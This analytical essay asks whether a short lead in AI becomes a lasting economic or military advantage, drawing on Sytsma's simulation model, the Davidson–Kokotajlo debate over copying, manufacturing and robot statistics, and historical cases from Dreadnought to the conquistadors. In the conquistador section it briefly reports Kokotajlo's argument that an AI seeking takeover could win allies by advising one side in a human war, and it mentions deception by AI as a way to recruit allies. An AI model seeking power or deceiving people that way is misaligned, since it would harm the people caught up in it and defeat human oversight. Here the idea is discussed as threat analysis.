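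With plenty of hardware, the lead widens if λx + λz is positive or if βρ exceeds λxλz. The second condition means that technology and use reinforce each other faster than they fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Then βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would widen with unlimited chips.

In this case, though, chips are scarce, and the lead widens only if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). The two sides come to 0.010 and 0.015, so the lead closes. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the two sides would be 0.020 and 0.0075, and the lead would widen. A chip shortage can therefore hold the leader back or protect it, depending on how much it reinvests. Both changes are slow, as the gap takes about 32 years to halve in the first version and 14 years to double in the second, which would take the leader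 from 20% richer to 44% richer.

### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years. Each range in the table covers two versions of the model, one in which investment responds slowly and one in which it responds quickly.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer |
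|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the lead never reached a hundredfold but was on course to keep widening. Sytsma also counts these as decisive economic advantages, although after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, a smaller gap than that between many pairs of rich countries.

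About a fifth of the runs converge regardless of the head start's length, but this is not evidence about real head starts, because in equations like these the parameters alone determine whether a gap eventually closes. A head start changes only the gap's initial size. The head starts are also large. With average values, and before any feedback or fading, a 24-month head start would make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower. A country whose output doubled every year while its rival's stayed the same would be only four times as rich after two years.

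Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs (96%) that reached a hundredfold gap. According to Sytsma, those 1,942 runs typically took about ten years to reach it, and a few took only three. The other 82 typically took 14.5 years, and reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in all but two of them.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress was self-reinforcing from the start in about five out of eight runs. More than three-quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about one in 18 of the roughly 1,500 others. The overall figure of about half therefore results mostly from the range he chose, and someone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself should expect a far lower figure.

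The top of that range depends on how much of the leader's progress leaks. Sytsma takes recent software progress, about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, and supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If only a tenth survived copying, the result would be 0.21. Chinese models have stayed three to eight months behind American ones, which suggests that much leaks now.

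Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace all human labour. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but that wider use of AI adds less while people still do most of the work. Using 10% more AI adds only about 1% to an economy's effective labour if AI accounts for a tenth of it, compared with about 9% if AI accounts for nine-tenths. The feedback from use would therefore be weak in the early years, when a short lead would have to take effect.

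The equations don't limit the size of the lead either. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, some runaway leads would level off at a large but finite size.

### What a late response achieves

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. In one response, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its supply of hardware. In the other, ecosystem containment, the follower limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries' markets.

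| Follower's response | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI progress is self-reinforcing | Hundredfold gap avoided if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

With self-reinforcing AI, even strong denial usually delays the hundredfold gap by only a little over a year, though it works about a quarter of the time if the follower acts much earlier. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. This conclusion fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the other runs, where strengthening a late response raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

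The results against self-reinforcing AI are poor partly because the response is mild. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5 in these runs, so AI progress still reinforces itself in most of them. A follower that could copy each new model within weeks might lower λx by much more.

### One leads in models, the other in factories

In every run the same side gets the head start in technology, use and hardware, whereas the real contest is more mixed.

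The equations also work for a divided lead. In another of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the development flywheel, technology and use feed each other strongly (β and ρ are both 0.9) and fade at the same rate (λx and λz are both −0.2). Suppose the leader's AI is 30% better but the follower uses AI 50% more, and hardware limits neither. Because the two links are equally strong, the sum of the gaps determines who wins:

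ln 1.3 − ln 1.5 ≈ −0.14

The sum is negative, so the follower takes the lead in AI quality after about ten months, and after three years it is about three times as rich. The starting figures are invented and the feedback is near the top of Sytsma's range, but the example shows that a feedback loop can favour the side with the weaker models. Sytsma likewise thinks China's ability to deploy and build on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

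Factories need a separate calculation, because the hardware in these equations is for computing. Suppose each side's industrial output doubles every D years once it has automated. The leader starts T years before the follower, whose industry is R times as large. By the time the follower starts, the leader's industry has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D). The leader is then ahead only if

2^(T/D) > R, or T > D × log₂R

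R depends on how manufacturing is measured. CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might* puts China's manufacturing value added at $4.66 trillion in 2023, and Trading Economics' *United States* puts America's at $2.91 trillion in 2024, which makes R about 1.6. R is about three when measured by gross output, which includes the parts and materials that factories buy from one another, based on 2020 figures in economist Richard Baldwin's *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*.

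The gap in robots is wider. China had 2,027,000 industrial robots at work in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025), and the United States had 393,700 (The Gilmer Mirror, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025). American factories installed 38,000 more in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026). The federation estimates that China installed about ten times as many.

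| What R measures | R | Head start needed if output doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 1.6 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Gross manufacturing output | 3 | 19 months | 38 months |
| Industrial robots at work | 5 | 28 months | 56 months |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 10 | 40 months | 80 months |

Value added is probably the best single measure of industrial size, but machines are cheaper in China, so a ratio in dollars understates how many China can make. Gross output may overstate the difference because it counts a part again each time the part goes into another product. Robots are a small share of a factory's equipment, but they matter more if the first task is to build robots.

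On the most favourable of these measures, if output doubled every year, an eight-month lead would bring American industry almost exactly level with China's, and a three-month lead would leave it about three-quarters the size of China's. If output doubled every two years, even an eight-month lead would leave it less than four-fifths the size. Dominance would require a much longer lead. To become ten times as large as China's, American industry would need a head start of four years if output doubled every year, or eight years if it doubled every two years.

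T is also measured from when each side's automated industry starts to expand, which may be long after its laboratories have the necessary models. If American firms took six months longer than Chinese ones to adopt the models, an eight-month American lead in models would become a two-month lead in industry. Binder's yearly doubling is a maximum rate, and growth would be slower at first.

R may change before either side has AGI. ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) cites a United Nations projection that the American share of world manufacturing will fall to 11% by 2030. If China kept its present share of about 28%, R would rise to 2.5, and the United States would need 16 months instead of eight at one doubling a year. But Baldwin (2025) found in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* that the shares moved the other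 way between 2020 and 2022, when China lost almost a percentage point of world output and the United States gained nearly half a point.

Allies could change the calculation far more. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) puts the United States at about 17% of world manufacturing, the eurozone at 15% and Japan at 5%. Together they make more than China, so they would need no head start. But the United States would have to share its best AI with its allies, and they would all have to act as one economy.

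### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The head-start calculation assumes that both sides eventually grow at the same rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster. He thinks this could happen once robots can build more robots. He illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. Suppose two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40, and k is 0.001, so that they initially grow by about 6% and 4% a year.

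| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output soon after year 16, so it must stop holding before then. But if the pattern lasted long enough, one country could produce nearly everything without attacking anybody. The head starts in the previous table would then be the minimum a leader needs to pull away from China. A leader with slightly less would fall further and further behind.

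Davidson calls his conclusions "lightly held" and raises several objections to them. One is that countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so if the United States kept its present share of about 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could band together and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest combined. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70%, if it rose as he says Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

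No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a country might accept this to gain dominance later, since fast growth would soon make up the loss. At one doubling a year, though, recovery would take 19 months, longer than any recent lead in models. Davidson considers a gradual break in trade more plausible.

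The members of a dominant bloc might also fear one another. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc that shares an ideology, or a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can buy the product, take it apart and learn from it. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build robots, which would then build more robots there. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a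 big lead in AI.

To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and might lose the customers to Chinese AI. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

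Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He supposes it has $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and the company has nine months before a rival gets equally good AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its capital doubled yearly, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson thought monthly doubling was unlikely immediately after AGI, but later added that the company might have much stronger AI by the time the race began, which makes its success more plausible.

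### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about copying. He replied that if AI made the leader's research a hundred times as fast, people elsewhere would still need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected spying to become much harder, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and no human employee would know them.

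Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different followers. Kokotajlo's follower had only human engineers, or AI far weaker than the leader's, while Davidson's had powerful AI of its own or could buy it from the leader's companies.

If human engineers need a year to copy a new robot, and the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, the leader would complete the equivalent of 100 years of research before the copy was ready.

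- If the follower has only human engineers, its copy is 100 years of ordinary progress out of date when it is finished.
- If the follower's AI makes copying ten times as fast, the work takes about five weeks and the copy is ten years out of date.
- If the follower's AI makes copying 100 times as fast, the work takes less than four days and the copy is one year out of date.

Whether an economic lead widens or closes depends on how much faster the leader's AI works than the follower's. At present the two are close enough for copying to work well. Kokotajlo expects a follower six months behind to be about 100 times slower at the height of a very fast intelligence explosion. Davidson accepted that such a follower might copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected AI progress to slow down eventually, which would give the follower equally good AI while the build-up of factories would still take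 years to finish. Kokotajlo expects that build-up to overlap with the intelligence explosion, so the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time its rivals had similar AI.

Much of their disagreement is therefore about doubling times. If factories and robots double every year, they grow by only about 40% in six months, and the follower Davidson describes has time to recover. If they double every month, they grow 64-fold in six months. Kokotajlo also assumes that no other country attacks the leader or cuts off its trade.

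They also disagreed about factories abroad. Davidson said that European factories would make the new robots. Kokotajlo replied that their location would not change the outcome, and compared them to the mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa and India. His comparison assumes that the leader could enforce its ownership. Davidson answered that the German government could tax production on German soil, and that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits by threatening to wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo agreed that other countries would collect a substantial share of the profits, but doubted that the money would help them if the leader refused to sell its best AI and machines. He also thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines in less than six months. Davidson thought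 that going to the suppliers would delay the leader by many months.

### Signs that a lead is widening

Sytsma advises governments to watch the feedback loops as well as the size of the lead. The most important question about them is whether better AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. Public test scores would show this only slowly. Epoch AI's index put American models about eight points ahead in May 2026. If that gap behaved like Sytsma's technology gap, in a year it would shrink to seven points with λx at −0.14 or grow to about ten with λx at 0.25. A single new model can change the gap by more than either amount, so analysts would need several years of scores, or evidence from inside the laboratories.

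Investment is easier to observe. Sytsma considers extra spending on AI infrastructure ranging from 0.3% of a country's output, roughly the current level of cloud spending worldwide, to 10%, which would resemble wartime mobilisation. In the earlier example with scarce chips, the lead starts to widen instead of close when this spending reaches about 6% of output. The threshold depends on the other parameters, but if one country's spending rose towards that level and its rival's did not, a lead in computing could start to reinforce itself.

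For factories, the best sign of whether an economic lead will widen or close is how quickly each country's stock of robots doubles. China's doubled in three years, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The American stock grew by 3% in 2024, The Gilmer Mirror reported, and would take 23 years to double at that pace. The United States has the better models but so far is adding robots much more slowly, and its lead in AI will not become an industrial lead until that changes.

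Measuring how long it takes to copy a product would help settle the argument between Davidson and Kokotajlo. Analysts could record the time between a company first selling a new robot or machine tool and a foreign competitor selling one that performs as well. If AI made new designs appear five times as often and this delay also fell to a fifth of its current length, Davidson would be right that copying keeps up. If the delay stayed at a year or two, each copy would be further out of date than the last.

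## Military leads that lasted and leads that did not

Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a new type of battleship, in December 1906. The first German ship of the same type, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Britain's lead was therefore 34 months, about four times the longest recent estimate of the American lead in AI models.

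### Britain makes its own fleet obsolete

A typical battleship of 1905 had four 12-inch guns and a speed of 15 to 18 knots, according to *Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016). *Dreadnought* had ten such guns and could keep up almost 21 knots. It made every earlier battleship obsolete, and Britain's navy had the most to lose, with some 50 older large warships according to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015). Critics accused Admiral Sir John Fisher, who led the project, of throwing away Britain's advantage. But Fisher knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway. British workers finished *Dreadnought* within a year, partly by using guns and turrets meant for other ships, while the first American equivalents took more than three years.

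The table counts ships by year, using the completion dates in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*. It includes battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour and higher speed. The yearly figures are approximate, because the source often gives a single date for a whole class of ships.

| End of year | British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers | German |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 |
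| 1908 | 4 | 0 |
| 1909 | 7 | 4 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 11 |
| 1912 | 25 | 16 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 |

Germany had almost caught up by the end of 1911. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) explains that Germany's 1906 navy bill provided for three large ships a year and its 1908 bill for four. Britain then outbuilt Germany. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 of these ships and Germany had 17. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the only time the two main fleets met in strength, Britain had 37 and Germany had 21. Britain had about 1.7 ships for every German one on both dates, even though its lead in design had ended years earlier.

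This supports the view that production decides the outcome, but shipyard capacity and the government's willingness to pay mattered more than total industrial output. Germany's economy doubled between 1889 and 1913, while Britain's grew by two-thirds, and by 1914 Germany was second only to the United States in industrial power. Britain still had more shipyards that could build battleships, and its government raised taxes to pay for the ships. Germany's government had political difficulty raising taxes and also had a large army to maintain. Echevarria notes that German battleship production fell after 1912, as money went to the army. China's large manufacturing sector would likewise decide a drone war only if its factories could make the right parts and its government were willing to pay for them.

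The British lead kept the German surface fleet mostly in port and protected a naval blockade of Germany, but it did not prevent the war or end it quickly. Germany eventually did far more harm with submarines than with surface ships. It had only 22 submarines in 1914, while Britain had 88.

*Dreadnought* also shows that a new weapon can reduce the advantage of a country that leads in existing ones. If AI made cheap drones good enough to replace crewed fighters and large warships, the United States would lose more of its present advantage than China would.

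### The tank in 1940

Britain sent the first tanks into battle in September 1916, and France followed in 1917. Germany built only about twenty of its own before the war ended, and the Treaty of Versailles then barred it from having any. In May 1940 Germany attacked France with tanks at the head of its army, and France surrendered six weeks later.

Better tanks do not explain the German victory. Weapons and Warfare counts 2,600 German tanks, of which 1,480 were light models armed with at most a 20 mm cannon. The French S35 and Char B1 had thicker armour and more powerful guns than their German equivalents, according to Beckhusen's *The French S35 Was a Good Tank Wasted by Bad Generals*. But the most common French tank, the Renault R35, was hardly faster than a walking soldier, and World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* rates its gun as little better than a grenade launcher.

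The Germans put all their tanks into ten panzer divisions, which also had motorised infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. Aircraft attacked whatever slowed the divisions down. Nearly every German tank had a radio, so a commander could redirect a whole column within minutes. The French and British spread many of their tanks among the infantry, and many French tanks had no radio.

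Much of the thinking behind this was British. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, Heinz Guderian, the communications officer who did most to develop the German method, studied the British theorists J.F.C. Fuller and B.H. Liddell Hart. In *British and French accountability*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro argues that success in the First World War later hurt the winners. Their old methods had worked, and they could afford large armies. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers, so its officers had a strong reason to get more from a small force.

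The German lead in method lasted about five years, from the first panzer divisions in 1935 until 1940. Other armies could have copied it, but few wanted to. According to The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, only the war convinced the other major armies, and even much of the German army, of its value. Other countries then copied it quickly. The United States set up an armoured force less than three weeks after France surrendered. The German army advanced further into the Soviet Union than it could supply itself, and the Red Army learned to fight in much the same way.

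RAND's *Military Reengineering Between the World Wars* (2005) compares how several armed forces adapted to the internal combustion engine. The British, Italian and American armies bought tanks but kept their old ways of working. The French army changed its ways of working, but based the changes on false assumptions about the coming war. Even the successful reformers, including the German and Soviet armies, found serious faults when they first went into combat, and they did well because they corrected those faults. Germany had eight months to make corrections between its invasion of Poland and its attack on France.

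Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that adoption matters most. Germany started well behind and won with weapons that its enemies also had. A follower eight months behind in AI models could do the same if its army learned to use the models first. In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a 1999 RAND study, Hundley finds that a military revolution gives an advantage to the first nation to develop and use it. The tank fits this finding only if "use" means using it well, since Britain had first used tanks in battle more than two decades earlier.

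### A hundred hours in the desert

In 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks and then drove them out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. Aschenbrenner uses this war as his model of a decisive technological lead.

Scharre's essay in Foreign Affairs traces the American military lead to work in the 1970s on computer chips, networks and satellites, which led to stealth aircraft, precision weapons and GPS navigation. By the 1980s, Soviet theorists worried that American sensors and guided weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in troop numbers, according to CSET. In an early demonstration of the lead in 1982, Israeli pilots in American F-15s and F-16s beat Syrian pilots in Soviet fighters by 87 aircraft to 2 over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley.

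Iraq could not respond during the war. Other countries took decades to copy the most difficult parts. The first American stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China's J-20 stealth fighter followed 34 years later, in 2017. The J-20 came 12 years after the American F-22, a fairer comparison because both are fighters, while the F-117 was really a small bomber. China did better with missiles. A witness told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014 that missiles were one of the few fields in which China's own research was good enough to build modern weapons.

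Some opponents found countermeasures that didn't require stealth aircraft. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. Serbian ground forces hid their vehicles and set out decoys, and most of the vehicles left Kosovo intact after 78 days of bombing.

The American technological lead won battles for at least twelve years, from the 1991 Gulf War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. It was less useful politically, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power after the first war and years of insurgency followed the second. The lead over China did not last. In 1994 the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich warned that long-term American dominance was not certain, and in 2021 the Belfer Center's *Great Military Rivalry* said the United States could no longer send its forces anywhere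 and operate at will.

### Biddle and the Iraqi sand walls

A purely technical explanation of Iraq's defeat in 1991 is that coalition forces could see and hit the Iraqis before the Iraqis could see them, so any army with Iraq's equipment would have lost just as badly. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American tank crews aim through smoke and blowing sand at targets more than two kilometres away.

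The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology had this effect only because the Iraqis made so many mistakes. Many Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi commanders also posted too few scouts to warn of an attack. US Marines also lost very few vehicles, even though their tanks were older and their other vehicles were thinly armoured. Biddle also drew on computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed much of an elite Iraqi brigade almost without loss. In the simulations, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis prepared their positions properly or the Americans had no thermal sights.

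In an invented example of how skill and technology combine, two armies have 1,000 vehicles each. One is careless and leaves 600 exposed, while the other is careful and leaves 50. A new weapon then raises the share of exposed vehicles an attacker destroys from 20% to 90%.

| Defender | Vehicles lost to the old weapon | Vehicles lost to the new weapon | Extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 120 | 540 | 420 |
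| Careful | 10 | 45 | 35 |

The new weapon is four and a half times as effective as the old one in both cases, but against the careful army it destroys only 35 more vehicles. A government that had seen it used only against the careless army would greatly overestimate what it could do against a careful one.

Biddle's explanation has limits. Some of the difference in skill came from technology, because GPS let the coalition's columns cross a desert with few landmarks and attack over ground the Iraqis thought impassable. Weeks of bombing had also cut off supplies and worn down the Iraqi troops, so we can't easily know how well they would have fought otherwise. The simulations covered only one battle. Even so, Kosovo supports his explanation, because a more careful army survived much better there against the same air forces eight years later.

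If Biddle is right, the value of an AI lead depends on the opponent. The inexperienced PLA might make mistakes that better American software could exploit. But the PLA has studied the Gulf War for 35 years and knows how dangerous it is to be seen. AI could also narrow differences in skill, as automatic guidance has done for drone pilots in Ukraine.

### Why a jet engine is harder to steal than a battleship

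Germany copied *Dreadnought* in under three years, while China took 12 years to even roughly match the F-22. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that such copying has become harder over the past 150 years, despite world trade and computer hacking, because weapons have become so much more complex.

In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), two researchers on military technology explain why modern weapons are hard to copy even with the blueprints. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a tiny error in one can ruin the whole. For example, a slight impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of the wrong width can destroy an engine. Blueprints leave out much of what prevents such errors because it is tacit knowledge, learned by doing the work and spread among thousands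 of engineers and technicians. In a War on the Rocks article, the Gillis cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who also say that knowledge that cannot be written down is very hard to steal.

The main example is the fighter jet engine. China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why.

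In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, argued that the comparison with *Dreadnought* was unfair because the battleship had mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He considered precision-guided weapons a closer match, and China had mastered those better than stealth. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis replied that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on turbines and steel that were quite new. They added that the F-22 also built on earlier work. On radar, the earlier F-117 looked about as big as a golf ball, and the F-22 about as big as a marble.

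China's progress since 2019 is mixed evidence on whether military leads last. China began fitting its own engines to the J-20 in about 2021. By 2025 outside estimates put the number of J-20s at 200 or more, above the 187 F-22s that the US Air Force had bought for its squadrons. China had also flown two new tailless combat aircraft by then. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots in Chinese-made J-10s shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-built Rafale, according to American officials. The United States still has a far larger stealth force, counting the F-35. The Gillis were right that copying would take decades of work, but China solved its engine problems sooner than their 2019 account suggested.

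They were wrong about drones. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", and that drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures and harder to build than most people thought. His reasons applied to large military drones that need satellite links and airbases. A small attack drone has few parts, and if one in ten fails, the pilot launches another. By contrast, the Gillis note in The Diplomat that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

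An AI lead might therefore last longest in complex military hardware such as jet engines and submarines, where a follower with equally good software would still lack the practical experience. But the leader would also need many years to build them. AI models themselves have been much easier to copy than engines. It is also uncertain whether AI could replace tacit knowledge. A model that could work out from test data why an engine had exploded would have been worth more to China in 2019 than to the United States, which already had working engines.

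### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

The most extreme precedents are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's reading guide cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage and argued that two such cases could not be a fluke.

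Other readers objected that the Spanish had brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population, including the emperor, before the final siege. The Spanish also had far more help than the usual troop counts show. Cortés took over hundreds of soldiers who had been sent from Cuba to arrest him, and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside him. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

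Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in control of the winner. On this view, the conquistadors' skill at recruiting allies is part of why they are a good precedent. In a 2020 essay he added the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports from Hormuz to Malacca for Portugal with a few thousand men at most. Disease can't explain those victories, because Asia already had the same diseases as Europe. But Albuquerque took harbours his ships could protect, and Portugal never conquered the great inland states.

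The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas support the view that a small force can win if its lead is large enough. Steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships came from many centuries of separate development, and the Aztecs and Incas had no warning of any of them. Inca fighters later adapted by riding captured horses, and an independent Inca state held out until 1572, but by then the Spanish held the cities and most of the wealth. By contrast, a country eight months behind in AI has similar models, spies and a good idea of what is coming.

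Kokotajlo's reply also applies better to an AI seeking power for itself than to one country trying to defeat another. To repeat what Cortés did, the United States would need large parts of China's population or armed forces to fight on its side. A lead in drone software would not help the United States find such allies, though deception by AI conceivably might.

### Fitting 1991 into eight months

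Aschenbrenner's comparison requires AI to pack decades of military progress into a short lead. If the leader has an advantage of G years of ordinary progress and is L months ahead, research must have sped up by a factor of

s = 12G / L

Aschenbrenner's figure of 20 to 30 years is about right for many of Iraq's tanks in 1991, which were 1950s designs. But Iraq's best tank, the T-72, was only about 12 years older than the American M1A1. The table gives the speed-up needed to produce each gap, with Britain's lead in 1906 rounded to three years.

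| Lead in AI models | *Dreadnought* (3 years) | M1A1 over T-72 (12 years) | Aschenbrenner's figure (20–30 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 times | 48 times | 80–120 times |
| 8 months | 4.5 times | 18 times | 30–45 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 12 times | 20–30 times |
| 24 months | 1.5 times | 6 times | 10–15 times |

If progress accelerates tenfold, as Aschenbrenner expects, an eight-month lead would be equivalent to 80 months at the earlier pace. That is more than twice as long as Britain's lead in battleships, but much shorter than the gap between the best tanks in 1991.

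The speed-up would also have to apply to building and testing. The small aircraft that proved the F-117's design first flew in December 1977, and the F-117 entered service almost six years later. At ten times the speed, that would take seven months. If the follower got equally good AI eight months after the leader and then worked just as fast, the leader would have the new aircraft to itself for eight months. In that time it would have to build enough of them, train the pilots, move everything into position and win. In 1990 the United States and its allies needed more than five months just to assemble their forces in the Gulf, and Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, let them.

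## Industrial leads that lasted and leads that did not

Britain's lead in battleship design lasted 34 months, but its lead in manufacturing lasted about a century. Germany needed a few good shipyards to copy *Dreadnought*, but copying the British economy also required coal mines, railways and a large workforce that could build and run machines.

### A Lancashire carpenter in Belgium

Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and almost a quarter by 1880, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

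| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

If the shares changed steadily after 1880, the United States overtook Britain in about 1892. It took longer to overtake Britain in output per person. On an index in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, Britain scored 100 in 1900 and the United States 69, but by 1913 the United States led 126 to 115. The textbook describes these data as far from perfect, but even if the errors were large, Britain's lead would still have lasted many decades.

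Parliament tried to protect the lead by banning skilled mechanics from leaving the country until the mid-1820s and exports of textile machinery until 1843. Many mechanics left anyway. Samuel Slater memorised the machines in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, and his sons began building spinning machines in Belgium in 1799, according to Macmillan's textbook.

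*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that Britain's bans on the emigration of mechanics and the export of machinery became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. For almost twenty years, mechanics could legally leave Britain, but it was still illegal to export the spinning machines they knew how to build. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, had to explain to customs officers in Boston how he had got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath.

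The methods leaked early, but Belgium didn't catch up with Britain. In 1800 Belgian manufacturing per person was 63% of Britain's. By 1860, after two generations of Cockerill machines, that share had fallen to 44% because Britain was growing faster. It recovered to 77% by 1913. Belgium had the know-how but still needed the rest of an industrial economy. The same was true of Germany, which mined only a fifteenth as much coal as Britain in the early 1820s, according to figures from Fordham University, and two-thirds as much by the early 1900s.

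### Hong Kong and Bengal

The clearest military benefit came in China. Britain went to war there in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Judging by the table, China still made roughly 24% of the world's manufactured goods in 1840 and Britain about 15%. Yet Britain won within three years, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade. British steamships could tow sailing warships up rivers against the wind, and Chinese forts and junks could do little to stop them.

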